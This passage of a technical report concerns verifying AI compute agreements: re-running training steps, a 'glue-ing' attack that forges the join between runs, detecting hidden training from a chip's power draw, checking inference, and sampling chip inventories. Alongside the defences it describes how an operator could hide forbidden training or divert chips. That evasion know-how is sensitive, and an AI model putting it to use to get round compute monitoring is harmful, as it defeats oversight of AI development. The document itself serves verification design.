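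This gives the inspector a second sample, drawn from the records. Shavit built on proof-of-learning, a 2021 method in which the checker picks pairs of neighbouring saved states, repeats the training between them and compares the results. The operator first hands over hashes of all the records, which commits it to them before it knows which ones the inspector will pick. It then brings the data itself to a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The cluster reports only whether the stretch of training passed. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed such clusters as infrastructure that had to be built.

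The arithmetic is the same as for chips. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, work through a run of 200 steps in which the checker repeats ten at random:

| False steps among the 200 | Chance that the ten include one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 41% |

If a given fraction of a training run's steps is false, a checker can sample a smaller share of a longer run and still have the same chance of finding a false step. Open-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model that the company Gensyn trained in 2026, took about 81,000 steps. If 1% of those steps were false, a random sample of 300, about 0.4% of the run, would have a 95% chance of including at least one false step.

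### Forged joins

An operator can misrepresent a whole training run by falsifying a single step. Suppose it trained a model on forbidden data and then continued with permitted data. It could keep the genuine records of the second part and replace those of the first with records from an innocent run. Re-running either part would reproduce its records, and only the step joining them would be false. A random sample of 300 of the 81,000 steps has a 0.4% chance of including that step. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have to re-run 95% of the steps.

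Baker and colleagues call this a "glue-ing" attack and conclude that random sampling is unlikely to detect it. They recommend running tests that take little compute on every stretch of training. The weights have to jump where one model is joined to another, so the inspector can measure how far they moved between consecutive saved states and look for an unusually large change. Models also tend to memorise data they have just trained on, so she can test whether each saved state shows signs of having memorised the data that supposedly came just before it.

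Re-running cannot detect some false declarations. The operator's code might overwrite the weights with values worked out beforehand and hidden in the training data. Repeating that step would give exactly the declared result, although no training took place. Baker and colleagues therefore ask both whether the declared work produces the declared result and whether anything else could have produced it. Re-running tests only the first. For the second, they suggest requiring code with the recognisable structure of ordinary training, random starting weights that anyone can regenerate from a short number, and a random order of data. The last requirement doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in much reinforcement learning. They also warn that all these defences are rules of thumb that had undergone only limited experimental testing.

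An operator can also overstate how much legitimate work its chips did. If it runs a job once but declares five runs, it can use the other four to hide chip-days spent on undeclared work. The inspector should look for near-duplicates among the declared jobs and ask why the operator needed them.

### What re-running has cost in practice

The three systems built in 2026 add overhead in different places. The software in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) checks during training. It takes a quick fingerprint of the model at every update and re-runs a random 1% of updates while the necessary data is still in memory. With a model of 2 billion parameters, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. Honest runs always pass by design. In tests, the system detected swapped, added or omitted training data with near certainty at any amount large enough to poison a model.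 A single forged update would usually escape, because it would have to fall within the re-run 1% to be caught.

The checking program runs on the trainer's own machine, which is the weak point for an arms-control inspector. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter the program. That may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, the use they have in mind, but it is much less reasonable when the trainer is a government with its own chip laboratories.

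*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) made training exactly repeatable on different hardware. Ordinary training isn't, because computers round after each addition and different chips add numbers in different orders. The paper's method uses the same order on all hardware, so anyone can repeat a step on another make of processor and expect every bit to match. An operator then can't pass off a small change as rounding error. Training ran about five times slower than with well-optimised software, so the example facility would lose four-fifths of its output if it ran every job this way.

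Matching bits does not always require such a sacrifice. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 steps exactly while fine-tuning existing models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their checker works after training ends, so to check one step it has to start from the nearest saved state and repeat every step in between. Open-1B's published states are 100 steps apart, so checking 300 random steps from them would mean repeating up to about 15,000 steps, or 19% of the run.

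They tried to reduce the work by choosing steps that looked odd, based on the changes in error and in weights that the trainer had reported. In their tests, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% when the fault was an altered learning rate (the size of the adjustments in training). When the trainer had skipped updates, the odd-looking group held only one of 15 false steps, and an audit with the same target took 38% longer than with plain random sampling. The savings are also somewhat overstated, because the researchers knew where the faults were when they set the sample sizes. An inspector would not know this, and an operator could smooth the changes it reports, so she should keep a large part of her sample purely random.

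Shavit argued that operators would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. By that standard, all three systems still have a high overhead for a whole facility. An inspector who only needs to confirm the approximate size of a job can ask for less evidence, since she does not need proof that no training example was altered.

### Recognising work from the current a chip draws

Unlike re-running, an instrument on the power cable does not depend on the operator's files. The newest evidence on what it can reveal comes from Kimpson's study of November 2026. He clamped a current probe around the cable supplying one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The permitted work was idling and the two phases of running a language model, reading a prompt and writing the answer. The forbidden work was training, done openly or disguised in one of five ways, such as alternating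 it with permitted work.

Earlier detectors learned from examples of training. The best recognised 97% or 98% of ordinary cases, but Kimpson reports that detection fell as low as 43% when an operator used a disguise missing from those examples. His own detector learned only from permitted work and flagged anything that differed from it. It examined the electrical current in five-second windows and raised an alarm when it flagged three out of five consecutive windows.

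| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Windows of training flagged, including all five disguises | At least 99.9% |
| Hidden episodes of 5 seconds to 4 minutes detected | 188 of 188 |
| Typical delay before the alarm | 3 seconds |
| Windows wrongly flagged while writing answers | 0.6% |
| Windows wrongly flagged while idle | 0.1% |
| False alarms in 8.8 hours of permitted work | 1 |

At a rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, probes on just 300 chips would raise about 800 false alarms a day. The true rate is uncertain, since the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. An inspectorate would need a way to resolve alarms without much effort, such as re-running the job that the operator had declared for that chip at that minute. Even a correct alarm would show only that the chip was doing something undeclared, and ordinary scientific computing set off the detector almost continuously.

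The detector failed when it learned from bad recordings. If the recordings left out a permitted activity, the detector usually raised an alarm whenever the chip did it, so the inspector at least knew something was wrong. It was more dangerous if training took place during the recordings, because the detector then accepted training as normal and raised no alarm later. Kimpson advises inspectors to witness the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly run known training to check that the alarm still sounds. The known training has to resemble the best-hidden work, because a detector that misses hidden training can still notice open training.

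The experiment covered one chip and one small model, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. A commercial operator serving dozens of models would have to declare and record all of them. A whole-facility meter does not require attaching anything to individual chips. In simulation, Kimpson and colleagues used this approach to catch at least 96% of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

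If the inspector puts probes on only a sample of chips, the operator can see which chips have them and do its forbidden work on the others. She could instead put identical sealed boxes on every chip and keep secret which ones contain a working probe. She would need about 700 working probes to have a 95% chance of covering at least one of 429 chips doing forbidden work. She would need fewer if she moved the probes at random during the run and the operator could not tell that she had moved them.

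### Running finished models

At many sites most of the declared work will be inference, which is easier to check than training because each answer can be checked separately. The inspector draws a random sample of prompts and repeats them with the declared model. Here too, honest repeats differ slightly. *DiFR* (2025) handles this by giving a trusted copy of the model the same random numbers the operator used and comparing its choice of each word fragment with the operator's. The test can detect whether the operator secretly served a coarser model that stores its numbers in 4 bits. Within 300 fragments, a coarser model scored as more suspicious than an honest one in over 99.9% of comparisons. A second version of the test, which compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations, needed only two fragments.

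This matters for the accounts because a coarser model needs less computing. An operator that declares the full model but serves the coarse one can answer every customer and still have chip time left over. Baker and colleagues mention another trick, in which the operator declares jobs whose answers it can predict without running the model. Asking for the intermediate calculations as well as the answers makes that harder.

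Baker and colleagues estimate that storing every prompt would cost only around 0.01% as much as producing the answers, but customers would worry about their privacy. To protect it, the operator could send the inspector only a hash of each prompt and answer. The inspector would pick a few hashes at random, and the operator would keep those conversations for a later check and delete the rest. She must pick only after the answers exist, or the operator could use the right model for the chosen prompts and a cheaper one for everything else.

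### Scientific computing and exempt chips

The same chips also run climate models and molecular simulations, which firmware cannot easily distinguish from training. Baker and colleagues suggest moving this work to other kinds of processors where possible. Otherwise the inspector can re-run parts of it, since a simulation, like training, produces a series of saved states, each computed from the one before.

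The inspector should sample declared scientific work as a separate stratum, because an operator who knew it went unchecked could hide training there. Covering such a small category takes few samples. Suppose it accounts for 5% of the example facility's chip-days, or 450,000 in 90 days. A training run of 10²⁵ operations hidden entirely in this category would fill 8.6% of those chip-days, so a random sample of 34 would have a 95% chance of including at least one from the run. If her check recognised disguised training only half the time, she would need 69 to have the same chance of detecting it.

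Shavit expected that some chips would have to be exempt from monitoring, for teaching, small experiments and work that the firmware could not classify. The inspector's conclusion would then apply only to the other chips. If 1% of the example facility were exempt, those 1,000 chips would supply 90,000 chip-days in 90 days, more than twice what the run needs. Exempting 400 chips would provide too little computing for a 90-day run but enough for one lasting four months.

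Limits on how exempt chips connect could make a larger exemption safe. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into small pods with slow links to the outside, so that the pods cannot exchange updates fast enough to train one large model together. An inspector can trace a pod's cables during a visit, but Shavit left open how to confirm that the chips had been wired that way all along. Seals on the unused network ports would give the inspector some evidence about the months between visits, and she could check a random sample of the seals, as she does with the chips.

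## Judging discrepancies and stating the result

An inspector who checks 300 chips at an honest site will sometimes find one that does not match its declaration. A technician may have replaced a faulty chip without updating the list, or mistyped a digit. A tray may be on its way to another site, or a chip may be halfway through a firmware update. Under a zero-acceptance plan each mismatch counts as a detection, so the two sides have to agree before the visit how they will separate honest mismatches from diversion.

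### How often honest sites produce mismatches

The replacement rate of 0.45% a year, which Avellar and Grunewald cite, comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports six replacements there, four among 448 A100s in 895 days and two among 608 H100s in 146 days. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.16% to 0.97% a year. At the example facility, that means between 160 and 970 replacements a year, with 450 as the best estimate. The rate for the H100s alone was about 0.82% a year.

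The count also leaves out the testing period before Delta opened, when staff replaced hardware and critical errors occurred almost ten times as often. A newly built hall will probably have more swaps than an old one.

Figures from other clusters count failures, and most failures don't lead to a new chip. Delta had more than 16,600 critical errors but six replacements. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, where many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. In the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), engineers running thousands of GPUs cut their daily failure rate from 2% to 0.1%, which is still about 3% a month. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes, or about 17,500 a year. That is 39 failures for every replacement expected at Delta's rate.

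The table shows how these rates affect a one-month-old list. The last row is an extreme case in which every failure leads to a swap.

| Assumption | Out-of-date entries | Chance that 300 picks include one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45% a year (all of Delta) | 38 | 11% |
| 0.82% a year (Delta's H100s) | 68 | 18% |
| 0.45% a year, but staff swap the whole tray of four | 150 | 36% |
| 2% a month (IBM's lower figure) | 2,000 | 99.8% |

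The age of the list matters as much as the rate. The draft superintelligence treaty allows up to 90 days between updates. At 0.45% a year, a list that old has about 111 out-of-date entries, and 300 picks have a 28% chance of including at least one. A list made the day before the draw has about one out-of-date entry, which reduces the chance to 0.4%. The easiest way to avoid false alarms is to have the operator's software produce a new list just before the draw. The inspector should compare it with the previous list, because an operator could use the update to drop chips it has sold. Every change should have a repair record.

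Even a new list can contain typing errors. If one row in 1,000 has a wrong digit, a sample of 300 chips has a 26% chance of including at least one chip with a wrong entry, so software should read the numbers from the chips. Firmware updates can cause far more mismatches. An update that takes ten days to reach all 100,000 chips at a site changes 10,000 a day, so the operator should pause it when the inspector announces her visit.

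Some chips will be in their slots but out of service. Delta's H100 servers were available 99.3% of the time, and one recovery from a memory error took 19 hours. At that availability, about 700 chips in the example facility would be down at any moment, and a sample of 300 would have an 88% chance of including at least one. The inspector can read the label on such a chip but not test it. She can't excuse it, because 700 is more than the goal quantity of 429. She should come back to it before the end of the visit, or send it to the laboratory if it still doesn't start.

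Remote challenges have the same problem. If a server challenged 250 random chips a day, an honest site would initially fail to answer about 12 challenges a week, so a few missing answers prove little. Operators also remove machines that are merely slow or that they no longer trust, as *From Detection to Recovery* describes for a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips. An inspector may therefore find an empty slot with no fault report.

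### Deciding which mismatches count

If every mismatch led to an accusation, most accusations would be against honest operators. An honest site that is visited monthly and checked against a month-old list has a 75% chance of at least one mismatch in a year. If one operator in 100 had removed 1,000 chips, only about 8% of the visits that found a mismatch would be to those operators.

The inspector can investigate every mismatch, excuse those with a repair record made before the visit, or accept a single mismatch and check more chips to compensate. She can also draw a second sample only if the first contains a mismatch:

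| What raises the alarm | Chips checked | False alarms, 38 out-of-date entries | False alarms, 150 out-of-date entries | Detection, 1,000 chips missing | Detection, 429 chips missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mismatch | 300 | 11% | 36% | 95% | 72% |
| Any mismatch without an earlier repair record | 300 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 95% | 72% |
| Two mismatches | 473 | 1.4% | 16% | 95% | 60% |
| Two mismatches in the first sample, or one there and another in a second sample | 320, then 256 if needed | 1.7% | 18% | 95% | 63% |

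The second row assumes that staff record 95% of repairs on time and that the operator has not invented records for the missing chips.

**Investigating everything** is practical at Delta's rate of about one mismatch in every nine visits, but it depends on the inspector recognizing false explanations. If she accepts half of them, the chance of detecting that 1,000 chips are missing falls from 95% to 78%, the same as if her check overlooked half of the fakes.

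Accepting one mismatch takes 173 more checks and makes the inspection worse at finding losses smaller than the one it was designed to detect. It also fails where innocent mismatches are common. If 2,000 entries were out of date for innocent reasons, the inspector would have to tell 2,000 mismatches from 3,000 to notice 1,000 missing chips. That would take about 2,600 checks, even if she knew exactly how many mismatches were innocent.

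Industry routinely uses such plans. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes tables of them for buyers who receive a single batch of goods. For a batch of 35,001 to 150,000 items and a limit of 0.8% defective, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020) specifies checking 500 items and accepting the batch if at most one is defective. A batch at the limit passes about 9% of the time. ISO tells users whose limit falls between two listed values to take the lower one, so a 1% limit at the example facility leads to the same plan. Under this plan, an honest site could have about 70 out-of-date entries and fail no more than 5% of the time.

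The ISO plan protects a seller whose defects are accidental. In an arms-control inspection, accepting a defect could mean ignoring a chip that someone has sold. ISO reduces this problem by letting a buyer who accepts a batch still refuse any individual item found defective. An inspector could likewise pass the site but insist that the operator account for the one missing chip. ISO also requires the parties to agree in advance what happens to a batch that fails, and permits a second inspection only if the buyer is satisfied that the number of defects is now low enough.

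The two-sample plan keeps false alarms almost as low as the plan that accepts one mismatch, and at the rate in the first row of the earlier table it needs only about 348 checks on average. But the inspector has to plan the second sample from the start. Suppose she plans for 300 chips, finds one mismatch and then decides to check another 173, because one mismatch in 473 would satisfy the plan that accepts one. If 1,000 chips are missing, there is now a 7.5% chance, rather than 5%, that she either finds no mismatches in the first 300 or finds one and then none in the next 173, and so fails to detect the loss. The two-sample plan in the table avoids this by making both samples larger.

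Repair records are the best of these options because they remove most false alarms without a larger sample. A valid record gives the serial numbers of the old and new chips, and the operator must have filed it before learning of the visit. However, an operator could prepare false records for chips it intends to sell. A thousand repairs in one month would stand out, but false records spread over a longer period would not. Delta's data are consistent with up to 970 replacements a year at the example facility, so an operator could add 500 false repairs to the expected 450 without contradicting the data. Those 500 chips would exceed the goal quantity of 429. The inspector therefore needs to see the removed chip or get confirmation from the manufacturer that it was returned.

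### When a gap has no explanation

According to the IAEA manual, checking the whole stratum after finding a defect is generally impossible. For chips, whether it is possible depends on the type of check. Sliding out all 6,250 trays in one hall would take over 2,000 hours, while attestation can cover every working chip. The IAEA expects inspectors most often to estimate how much the defects matter, rather than check the whole stratum or repeat the inspection once the plant has corrected its records.

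The estimate starts with the largest number of defects that is reasonably compatible with the sample. In the manual's store of 360 plutonium containers, an inspector who checks 48 and finds no defects can state with 95% confidence that no more than 21 are defective. If she finds two defects, the limit rises to 44. These are the equivalent figures for 300 chips at the example facility:

| Unexplained mismatches | Best estimate for the site | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
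|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 992 |
| 1 | 333 | about 1,570 |
| 2 | 667 | about 2,080 |
| 3 | 1,000 | about 2,560 |

The manual's own formula for samples with defects gives 1,739 in the second row, because its approximation is rough when defects are few. In either case, finding one missing chip in the sample reveals little about how many are missing overall. Even if only 17 chips were missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 5% of the time.

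The IAEA then works out how the mistakes affect the plant's accounts. In its worked example, inspectors check 989 containers at a uranium fuel plant and find 16 mistakes, some too high and some too low. Scaling these up to the unchecked containers gives a net error of 212 kg in the direction that would help a diverter, but the true figure could be anywhere from 580 kg in that direction to 156 kg in the other. Because this range includes zero and its worse end is well below the goal amount of 1,500 kg, the IAEA concludes that the mistakes have no large effect.

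Inspectors can't offset errors against each other when they check chips. An extra kilogram of uranium in one container makes up for a missing kilogram in another, but an extra chip in hall B does not account for one missing from hall A, because the missing chip may be in use at a hidden site. Even if a chip has been replaced with a genuine one of the same model, the inspector still doesn't know where the original went. Inspectors should therefore count every unexplained absence and trace the removed chips, regardless of the total number in the facility.

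### What a clean sample supports

If all 300 sampled chips are in order, the inspector can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the chips on the list are defective. This means that if 1% or more were defective, fewer than 5 in 100 such samples would contain no defective chips. The 95% is not the probability that the operator complied, which also depends on how likely a violation was before the visit.

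Consider two governments that receive the same clean report. One trusts the operator and thought there was a 10% chance that it had removed 1,000 chips. The other suspected it strongly and put the chance at 90%. Bayes' rule gives the chance each should assign afterwards:

chance after = (chance before × β) / (chance before × β + 1 − chance before)

Here β is 4.9%, the chance that the sample fails to detect 1,000 missing chips. The formula assumes that an honest site always produces a clean report once its repairs are explained.

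| Chance of a violation before the visit | After a clean sample, if the violation is 1,000 chips | After a clean sample, if the violation is 100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 8% |
| 50% | 5% | 43% |
| 90% | 31% | 87% |

The suspicious government still puts the chance of a violation at nearly one in three, and it is reading the evidence correctly. A second clean visit with a fresh sample would reduce that estimate to about 2%. If it suspects that only 100 chips were removed, the report barely changes the government's estimate.

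### A model statement of results

Avellar and Grunewald would have each inspection end with a report giving the number and serial numbers of the chips checked, any discrepancies, the explanations or proposed corrections, and recommendations for further action. Those items let an official follow up a particular chip. To judge the strength of a clean result, a reader also needs the goal quantity, the detection probability, the identification probability and the list that the sample came from. A statement with all of these might read:

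> On 31 March we drew 300 entries at random from the operator's list of 100,000 accelerators, dated 1 March. The operator had deposited a hash of the list before the draw. We planned the sample to have a 95% chance of including at least one missing or substituted chip if there were 1,000 or more. We located and tested the chips for all 300 entries. One serial number differed from the list. A repair record dated 9 March explains the difference, and we have examined the chip that was removed. We conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1,000 of the listed chips were missing or substituted. This assumes that our test detects every substitute. If it detects only half, the limit is about 2,000. The conclusion does not cover chips absent from the list, or the work that the chips had done before our visit.

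Giving both limits lets readers who doubt the test apply their own judgement.

If the inspectors had found an unexplained gap, the third paragraph would give the estimate of 333 defective chips and the limit of about 1,570. It should not describe the site as "99.7% compliant", because that figure is only the share of the sample that was in order, and more than 1,000 chips could be missing.

### Errors that a reader can spot

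Most errors in a report can be detected if the inspectors disclose the formula for drawing the sample, the serial numbers and the time of each check, at least to the parties to the agreement.

| Error | How it shows | What 300 planned picks then support |
|---|---|---|
| Three chips are hard to reach, so the inspector checks their neighbours | The serial numbers differ from those that the draw produces | Fewer than about 2,560 defects, if the three count as mismatches |
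| She stops after 200 because everything is in order | The time stamps end early, or the total is below the plan | Fewer than about 1,485 defects |
| The operator corrects two entries during the visit and she reports no defects | The list changed after the draw | Fewer than about 2,080 defects |
| She reuses the sample from an earlier visit | The two samples share many chips, when independent draws would share about one | No new evidence about the other 99,700 chips |
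| She reports "95% confidence" without a quantity | The report has no goal quantity or percentage | Fewer than 1,000 defects, if the 300 checks were clean |

Replacing a sampled chip because it is hard to reach does the most damage to the sample's validity. The IAEA calls it unacceptable to inspect only items that are easy to reach. An inspector who can't reach a chip should report it as unresolved.

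Ignoring errors once the operator has corrected them is an easier mistake to make in good faith. After the operator fixes the two wrong rows, the list looks accurate, but the corrections cover only rows the inspector sampled. The IAEA warns that similar errors may remain among the unchecked items, and it includes the corrected ones when it estimates how many.

Stating a confidence level without the limit on defective chips makes weak inspections look as good as strong ones. An inspector who checked only 30 chips and found them all in order could truthfully write "95% confidence", but the claim would be that fewer than about 9,500 chips were defective. A reader can check such claims by reversing the 3N/D rule for sample sizes. If the sample has no defects, the limit, as a fraction of all the chips, is roughly three divided by the number checked.

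Stopping at the first mismatch causes the opposite error. If the 20th chip is missing and the inspector stops there, the rate of one in 20 gives an estimate of 5,000 missing chips. If she finished the sample and found no others missing, the estimate would be 333.
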